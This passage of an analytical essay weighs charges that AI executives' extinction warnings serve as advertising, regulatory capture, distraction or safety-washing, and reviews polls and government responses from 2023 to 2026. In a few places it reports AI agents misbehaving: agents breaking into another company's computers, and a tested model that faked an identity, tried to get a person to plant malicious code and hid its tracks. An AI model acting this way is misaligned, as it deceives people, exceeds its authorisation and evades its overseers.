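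Other conservatives made similar arguments that month. National Review, as quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, was "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation" and feared that Washington would turn Anthropic and OpenAI into "virtual utilities", protected from competition like a local electricity company. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) asked readers to set aside "the apocalypse talk" and picture AI as an ordinary technology that changes the economy. It argued that the safety rules would then do little except protect the companies already in the lead.

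People who want regulation worry about regulatory capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because the regulations came from big business in the first place.

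The best reply is that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens with little public attention, but the warnings have made AI a prominent issue early. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group. An industry gains political weight as it grows, so a government that regulates early faces a weaker opponent. Specialists and lobbyists also lose some control over AI policy once voters care about it. Leicht expects, in *Seductive Salience*, that policy on a prominent issue will respond more to consumer prices than to the technology. If so, a company that frightens the public to get a particular law may get a very different one.

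One of Townhall's own examples supports this reply. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, which fits slow capture. But Townhall's other example weakens the reply. Few laws have attracted more public argument than the Affordable Care Act, and health insurers still got a requirement that Americans buy their product. Publicity didn't prevent that, although it may have helped to undo it, since Congress later cut the penalty for ignoring the requirement to zero.

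Leicht also advises people who want precise policies to keep them out of public view, and those are the policies a company would find easiest to shape. Voters may decide whether the government tests AI models, but they are unlikely to follow arguments over who counts as an independent evaluator or what a model must do to pass. Sacks's objection to METR is therefore stronger than his general claim about fear. The worry about Hassabis's summer 2026 proposal for a self-regulatory body is also stronger than that claim. The body would be modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the idea, but would themselves prefer Congress to create an expert agency that also enforces competition and protects people's data.

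Amodei answered the charge in August 2026, writing on X that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as leading to capture, while people outside that bubble see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought that both views were too simple and that the answer depends on the content of the regulation. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies. Readers can check this against the details of a bill. For example, a rule that applies only to the largest models costs a small startup nothing until it tries to build one, and by then it will be spending so much on computing that an audit is a minor expense. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to the rules, but says that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford an audit. An approval process could still hurt Meta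 by delaying its models, which trail the best ones by about four months.

Amodei's request for help with antitrust law is also weaker evidence than Sacks suggests, because companies that honestly wanted to slow down together would need the same permission as companies that wanted to form a cartel.

The people who accuse AI companies of spreading fear to capture regulators have interests too. Sacks invests in startups, and LeCun, whom Lovely calls one of the loudest promoters of the claim, worked for Meta when he made it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and caution that executives and investors who accuse others of it may be acting in their own interest. They define capture as industry using regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare, so a company can also capture policy by keeping rules weak.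 Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the arguments companies and governments most often use to justify capture are that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These arguments are closer to Sacks's than to Amodei's, and an industry that wanted to escape regulation altogether would have little reason to talk about extinction.

### Delay and distraction

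Critics who focus on AI's present harms think the industry had a good reason to warn of extinction, because a distant danger can crowd out laws about present ones. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. This delayed regulation, because lawmakers could always wait for the next study.

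Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives gain time by exaggerating a future harm so that present ones look small, and by suggesting that only the makers of such a dangerous technology know how to control it. By contrast, he observes, even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to explain, always played down its risks.

His main evidence is the timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Musk and others signed the open letter to call for a pause, but none of them paused. Earlier official lists of AI's risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, had not included the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the statement on extinction risk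 and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril thinks Musk had used the trick before. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a passenger capsule system that existed only in theory, and Kayser-Bril says he did so to derail plans for a high-speed train in California. But the argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, while politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

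Calo argues that such a diversion would take little of companies' money or staff time. Fixing biased systems, protecting workers and cutting AI's energy use would take a lot more of both. "Mitigating the risk of extinction", he predicted in 2023, would mean vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He noted that Altman had signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome. Calo wrote that the public can in theory worry about both kinds of harm, but money and attention are finite, and the statement's signatories had asked for "priority".

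Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that well-meaning academics and campaigners can accidentally help the companies by talking about extinction. They also say that some researchers who study present harms want safety advocates to admit this, even if the risk is real. The next section is about whether the warnings have drawn public concern away from present harms.

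### Safety-washing

Safety advocates who believe in the danger complain instead that lab leaders treat admitting the danger as a way of dealing with it. JD Vance, the US vice president, is not one of these advocates, but he made the obvious objection in September 2026 when he said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Someone who continues work he thinks might kill everyone would normally seem dishonest or reckless, but a public warning can make him seem responsible to his employees, to the people who should regulate him, and to himself.

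A company cannot train a model without its employees, and the ones who understand the danger best are the most likely to refuse. If their chief executive called the risk nonsense, some of them would leave. When he says he shares their fear, he can tell them that the best place to reduce the danger is inside the company. The Week reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at Anthropic, puts the odds that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, puts them at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Most people would leave an employer they thought had even a small chance of killing their families. Such researchers may be right to stay if their work lowers the risk. Coxon reached the opposite conclusion and left within about four months, so a chief executive's candor doesn't keep everyone.

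A warning can make a company look responsible to regulators. Von der Leyen praised voluntary rules right after repeating the industry's fears, as we would expect if an executive's concern reassures officials that somebody competent is already in charge. A warning can also give officials an excuse not to regulate. Vance argued that the companies building the most advanced models already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, so he treated their admission as a reason for the companies, not the government, to act. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that industries could "self-regulate". Neither man needed the warnings to oppose new laws, but Vance could hardly have made his Frankenstein remark about an industry that called its product harmless.

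The effect on the speaker's own conscience is the hardest to check. Saying that AI might kill everyone feels like doing something about it, especially if the speaker loses friends or customers for it. He can then tell himself that he warned people, that he asked for rules, and that responsibility lies with the governments that ignored him. Each of these can be true while he goes on training larger models. This form of safety-washing requires no lies, so proof that Amodei or Altman is sincere would not rule it out.

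Lab leaders can reply that the race would continue even if one company stopped. Shakeel Hashim, writing in the Guardian, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies slowed down but each has a strong incentive not to. A leader in that position can, without contradiction, keep racing while asking a government to make everyone stop. Krueger thinks this is roughly what many executives are doing. He thinks they are desperate because they expect to build something that scares them within a few years, and they want an outside force to defuse the race. He also thinks that money drives them, and that some people in the industry would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.

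This reply works better for an executive who asks governments to make everyone stop than for Amodei, who calls stopping infeasible. Krueger considers that belief the main mistake. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so governments could end the race by denying everyone access to them. If he is right, executives who say a halt is impossible are making it harder to achieve.

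"Somebody else will build it" was also a weaker excuse when the companies began, because fewer rivals were trying to. Yudkowsky and Soares say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against relentlessly training larger systems, the work that led to today's chatbots. The founders helped create the competition they now cite as their reason for continuing.

### Which charges can be true together

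People often combine these charges as if each one strengthened the others. The table sets out what each assumes.

| Charge | Is the danger of extinction real? | Does the speaker mean the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | It can be real or not, as long as the audience believes AI is very powerful | Either; Serazio and Calo both allow for sincerity |
| Regulatory capture | Exaggerated, in the version that Sacks and Townhall hold | No for Sacks, though a sincere company could also gain from favorable rules |
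| Delay and distraction | Remote or imaginary | Probably not for Kayser-Bril; mostly yes for Calo |
| Safety-washing | Yes | Either; a sincere speaker may be excusing himself |

The claim that the warnings are advertising requires the fewest assumptions, because a warning can sell AI whether or not AI is dangerous. It can therefore be true alongside any of the other claims.

The distraction and safety-washing arguments rest on incompatible views of the danger. Kayser-Bril thinks the fear of extinction comes more from *Terminator* than from facts and draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Safety advocates think extinction is the worst harm AI could cause and that executives have done far too little to prevent it. Both accuse the executives of avoiding responsibility, but Kayser-Bril wants less talk of extinction, while safety advocates want companies to act on the risk.

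Sacks's version of capture also conflicts with the safety-washing charge on the facts. A cartel raises its members' profits by holding something back, so companies that formed one around the pace of AI would have to slow down. That would be part of what safety advocates ask for, whatever the companies' motives. If they only talked about pacing and kept racing, there would be no cartel on speed, though they might still gain from expensive rules.

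The capture and distraction arguments also seem to contradict each other, because Sacks says the companies want regulation and Kayser-Bril says they fear it. Bristow and colleagues describe a way for both to be partly true. A company can call for strict rules on extremely powerful systems, which few rivals could build, while avoiding rules on the products it sells today. Such a company would support laws on the most advanced models and fight laws on privacy, copyright and discrimination. A company that fought both would look much more like one that doesn't want regulation at all.

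## Whether the warnings changed public opinion

Several arguments for and against the warnings depend on what ordinary people believe. A warning can sell AI only to people who take it as a sign that the technology is powerful, and Sacks's complaint about fear-mongering makes sense only if the public is afraid. Advocates hope that people no longer laugh at the idea of extinction. Polls show fairly clearly that many Americans take it seriously, but are less clear about how many do, whether the number has grown since 2023, and how much company leaders influenced it.

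### How many people expect it

In October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked American adults how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters from the following summer. Two more polls appeared in September 2026, one by the London firm Public First for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the other by Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

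| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025; 1,770 adults | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% together, after rounding) |
| The Argument, in Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
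| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026; adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Between 27 and 73 percent of Americans expect or fear the end of humanity, depending on the question. Much of that spread must come from the wording and the answer choices.

The Yahoo and Politico polls, taken eleven months apart, found 53 and 63 percent. The ten-point gap is much too large to be chance, but that alone doesn't show that opinion rose by ten points. Yahoo/YouGov gives its margin of error as 3.1 points and Politico's pollster, Public First, gives 2.2, which means that about 95 percent of such samples should land within that distance of the true figure. The margin for the difference between the two polls is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(3.1² + 2.2²), or about 3.8 points.

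YouGov and Public First asked about different things, so the difference between their results is not a trend. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster would probably tell YouGov that it is "not very likely" and tell Public First that the risk is moderate. That person would count toward Public First's 63 percent but not YouGov's 53 percent. If we leave out the people who chose "moderate", Public First's figure drops to 37 percent, and fear appears to have fallen by 16 points rather than risen by 10.

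The Yahoo question also had no "not sure" answer, although 13 percent of the same people said they were unsure when YouGov asked about AI's overall effect on humanity. Some of the other answers suggest that people hadn't thought very hard. In the same list, 61 percent said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent said it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24 percent must have agreed with both. And while 53 percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, only 47 percent said its effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least 6 percent expected AI to destroy humanity but didn't describe its effect as mostly negative. Some respondents probably agree with any statement they are shown, which pushes all of these numbers up.

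People who expect extinction from AI rarely treat the issue as a political priority. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and included it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing people in tests with 1,063 participants.

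The September figures were similar outside the United States. Public First also polled more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 percent of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk. Americans were more fatalistic than average, with 17 percent thinking destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 percent.

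### The same question over three years

YouGov's polls can show a trend because they repeat the same question. They ask "how concerned, if at all," people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, before the executives signed the statement on extinction risk, 46 percent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 percent of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36 percent of 1,110 by the start of December 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs). It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent of 1,112 people in late June (YouGov, 2025).

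Sampling error can't easily explain the seven-point fall during 2024. The six-point rise in 2025 only just exceeds the 5.7-point margin of error for a change between two polls the size of the June poll, which had a margin of about 4 points.

Concern was higher before the executives signed the 2023 statement than at any point YouGov measured in the next two years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the statement frightened the public. Concern then rose in the first half of 2025, when neither Altman nor Amodei had returned to writing at length about the dangers. This makes it less likely that concern had faded earlier because the leaders had moved on to more hopeful subjects, as both men had by late 2024.

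By September 2026, the average hid a split between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about extinction. Three years later, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same executives' warnings, but only liberals became more worried. President Trump had been dismissing the warnings, which may have canceled their effect on conservatives. Liberals may also have grown more suspicious of an industry whose fast growth he supports. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

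The split probably opened before the autumn. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults almost the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. This is only a hint, because the figures are by party rather than ideology and the question wasn't specifically about AI.

YouGov's question has a flaw too. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people can be concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. This ambiguity matters less for a trend than for a single poll, because it was there every time YouGov asked.

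Two other long-running questions show a similar pattern, though they concern AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who are more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, including in June 2026. ChatGPT reached a mass audience in the year of the jump, and the executives signed their statement that same year. ChatGPT seems the more likely cause because far more people noticed it.

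Quinnipiac asks Americans whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September the figure was 53 percent, so it didn't rise over the six months that included the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call to slow down. Amodei's January essay appeared during the earlier rise, but a 20,000-word essay is unlikely to have caused an 11-point change. People can also become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about how AI will affect their daily lives.

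Reuters/Ipsos did report a rise that autumn. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since Ipsos began asking in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of people. That is 1.36 points for September and 1.33 points for August, if August's sample was about 1,300, which is a reasonable guess. Combining them as before gives 1.91 points for the difference, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 3.7 points, so the three-point rise could be noise.

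The three-point change is within the margin of error. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two polls of this size would differ by three points or more about one time in nine. With the 3-point margin Ipsos gives for the September poll, the difference between the two polls would have to exceed 4.2 points to fall outside the error. To be reasonably sure of a three-point change, Ipsos would have needed roughly 2,000 people in each poll. Opinion may well have shifted in that month, but these polls aren't good evidence that it did.

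### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Even a clear rise in public concern in September 2026 would be hard to attribute to any one event. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers that summer, and the news was still coming out. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and that his colleague Hubinger publicly backed his warning the next day. Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, and Public First started polling for Politico on September 13.

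We can't tell from a poll taken after all of these events which one mattered. The events were also connected. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so readers who seemed alarmed by his essay may have been alarmed by the attack. People also hear an executive's warning differently when it concerns a real incident than when nothing has happened recently. If the effect of the warning depends on the incident, it makes little sense to ask what share of the effect belongs to each.

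Comparing people who had heard the warnings with people who hadn't is not enough to show whether the warnings changed opinion, because people who follow AI news were different to begin with. In YouGov's poll from late 2024, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, against 36 percent of all respondents. The Reuters/Ipsos poll could be used for this comparison, because 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown. But a gap between followers and non-followers in 2026 could simply be the gap that already existed in 2024.

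The order of events is clearer for the opinion that AI should develop more slowly. In May 2025, more than a year before Amodei called for pacing, 77 percent of respondents to the Axios Harris poll wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The only other option was to go fast and risk mistakes, which few people would choose, so 77 percent is probably too high. Still, essays written later can't have caused this preference.

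Later polls also found a preference for slowing AI development, though its strength varied. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing down would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad one. In Public First's poll, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent favored carrying on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll the next month, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Executives seem to have come around to a view on the pace of development that the public already held.

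Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers decide at random what each person sees. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short opening texts, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all of them from real news in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

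Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, and both results held up after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale in June. These results are the best available reason to think talk of extinction can change minds at all, but the effect was small and was measured immediately after people read five alarming headlines in a row. The study tested news coverage of the idea, so it doesn't show what a chief executive's name would add or how long the effect lasts.

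### Trust in the people who give the warnings

Most Americans don't share the view of many critics that the leaders' warnings are advertising aimed at the public. In Politico's September poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had "not so much" trust in the leaders of AI companies or none at all, including 45 percent who had none. Another 21 percent had some trust and 3 percent had a lot. If the two polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean what they say about extinction but don't trust them. That position is reasonable, since the leaders say their products may kill people and keep making them.

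Americans are more likely to see unflattering motives in AI companies than good ones. In May 2026 YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults for CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Big majorities thought companies encourage the use of AI to gain more power and replace workers, while smaller majorities thought they do so to advance science or make everyday tasks simpler. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use, so distrust of the companies hasn't led to much trust in government regulation.

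The share of people with some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, which is still above the levels of 2023 and 2024 (Gallup, 2026). Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Gallup asked about all businesses that use AI, so the results are weak evidence of how much people trust Altman or Amodei in particular.

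Two polls count against the idea that warnings make AI companies look responsible to the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If the warnings were meant to persuade the public that competent people were in charge, they have failed. They could still reassure employees and officials, who matter more to the charge that warnings excuse continued racing.

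### Whether extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics have long charged, as AlgorithmWatch does, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the charge were true of the public, people would care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs just after reading about extinction.

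Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms, and mostly found no such effect. In February, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 on the five-point scale. In June the increase was 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant after the correction. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had seen.

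One result suggested that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and when researchers test that many, a few will look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the probability of a result this large by chance was 5.1 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. In the larger June study, the effect was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been zero. Any distraction therefore seems small and hard to reproduce.

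The polls are consistent with the experiments. Worries about AI seem to rise together more often than one replaces another. Between March and June 2025, when concern about extinction rose by six points in YouGov's surveys, the share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and the shares very concerned about dependence on technology and lost creativity each rose by five points. Polls on job losses are mixed. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. But Pew, which asked all adults about the next 20 years, found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

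Present harms also come first when people explain why they worry about AI. Pew Research Center asked the 57 percent of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words (*Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 2025). The most common reason, given by 27 percent, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18 percent mentioned false information, and 17 percent mentioned people's ability to control AI. That last group, about one American in ten, includes people who simply think the law will be too slow. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, after weeks of news about rogue agents, 52 percent were still more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting by themselves.

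Less is known about news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT to support the claim that alarmist stories are often about extinction. That doesn't show that those stories replaced others, since a newspaper that runs more stories about AI can run more of both kinds.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested each premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their version of the argument, such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allowing companies to keep the debate on future risks, and leading politicians to write laws about future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether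 it would distract anyone.

- **Investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More money could also pay for work on present harms.
- **Executives in policy debates.** Executives are prominent, but so are academics and campaigners. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing risks down, so power and money explain the prominence better than talk of extinction does.
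- **Companies' choice of subject.** Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer the debate toward the future. They point out that Google took its Gemini image generator offline over historically inaccurate pictures, and that OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of using agreements that stopped staff from telling regulators about risks.
- **Legislation.** California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

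They also reject the inference that these effects distract from other problems, because attention to one problem doesn't always reduce attention to another. They cite 2023 work by Grunewald, which found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organizations working on it were still being funded. They accept that some tradeoffs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

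The argument about investment is convincing, but the one about companies' choice of subject is weaker. Google fixed its image generator because the pictures were embarrassing, and a company can respond to a scandal while preferring to talk about something else. The examples of legislation are all American, whereas Kayser-Bril's main complaint is about Europe. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause and is therefore on one side of the dispute, though this doesn't make the analysis wrong.

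The larger gap in this evidence is that nearly all of it concerns the public, while the charge is mainly about lawmakers. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger ten out of ten. Legislatures have limited hearing days, staff and drafting lawyers, and regulators have limited budgets, so attention to one danger often does leave less for another. Search data and survey ratings can't measure that effect. To test for it, researchers would need to count hearings, parliamentary questions and enforcement spending on each kind of harm before and after May 2023, and allow for ChatGPT having made every AI topic more prominent at about the same time.

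The anecdotes are mixed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears about human existence distract policymakers, which suggests that its members thought the danger of distraction was real and were on guard against it. García Martínez's briefings suggest that concerns about extinction and present harms can also help each other, since she attributes some of her campaign's support to a present harm, sexualized deepfakes.

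## Whether the warnings led to laws

In 2023 and again in 2026, governments responded to AI within months of prominent warnings from company leaders. A lot else happened in both years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings caused the responses.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to separate such causes in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that a "policy window" opens, making a law possible, when officials recognize a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political moment is favorable, for example after an election. These conditions usually develop separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it, and a crisis can draw attention to a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

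An executive's warning could persuade officials that a problem exists, give them a proposal, or make it safer for a politician to act. For each government response, we can ask which of these the warning did, whether officials credited the executives, whether the response binds companies, and what else could explain it.

### Britain and the United States in 2023

ChatGPT had drawn officials' attention to AI before anyone signed the statement on extinction risk. Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House on May 4, 2023, almost four weeks before the statement appeared. In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including a promise to test models before release. One of them was Meta, whose leaders hadn't signed the statement, so companies didn't have to believe in extinction risk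 to make these promises.

The link to the statement is much clearer in Britain. In October, Rishi Sunak quoted it in a speech and said there was "even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. He accepted that some experts think this will never happen, but argued that leaders should act anyway because the consequences would be so serious. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international expert panel, like the one on climate change, to report on the science.

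Sunak attributed the statement to hundreds of leading AI experts, so the scientists' signatures probably mattered to him at least as much as the executives'. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because ministers couldn't write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. The new institute had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

Britain then hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. It invited China and countries such as Kenya and Saudi Arabia that earlier talks among rich countries had left out. Delegates discussed "rogue AI" that escapes human control, but concluded that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In other words,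 they accepted extinction as a subject for research, but didn't see it as a reason to regulate the models companies were already selling.

The summit offers some support for the charge that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Britain chose to use the summit's limited time and seats for the most advanced models. CSIS reported that most of the campaign groups in town met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited, and that many critics thought powerful companies had co-opted AI safety. Harris raised the same objection more politely in a speech at the US embassy, asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm.

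Harris's own government had just issued the most demanding measure of the year, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, which President Biden signed on October 30. Companies planning to train a model with significantly more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had to notify the government first and later share their safety test results. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the order but pointed out that companies could comply without adopting adequate safety practices. Most of the order told federal agencies what to do, including on privacy and civil rights, and a later president could cancel all of it with a signature.

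In Kingdon's terms, in 2023 there was a recognized problem and there were sympathetic governments, but there was no agreed proposal. The statement on extinction risk named no policies, so officials who wanted quick results had to look elsewhere. The companies already had some proposals, such as testing their own models and publishing safety policies. Six companies published such policies at Britain's request before the summit, and the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct.

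The companies could benefit from this without planning it. A binding American law was also unlikely regardless of the statement, because Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, didn't regard the result as enough, and wrote that voluntary commitments were "no substitute for binding legal requirements".

### The reversal of 2025

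Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, at an AI summit in Paris, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He also said that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and a few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

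That July, the White House published a plan that called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The American safety institute has also changed its name twice. The law firm WilmerHale gives the current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

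Altman and Amodei had moved on to more hopeful subjects by then, but the election is a simpler explanation for the change in Washington. A new administration is one of the most common reasons policy windows open or close. Nothing had happened to show that the danger was smaller.

Britain's institute survived the reversal because, unlike a set of promises, it had staff and a budget. The Week reported that in 2026 a British government agency tested an Anthropic model that assumed a fake identity, tried to persuade a person to put malicious code into publicly available software, and hid its tracks when it failed. The agency was probably the institute, which would mean that Sunak's response to the 2023 statement was still producing evidence about dangerous models three years later.

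### Whether talk of extinction weakened the EU AI Act

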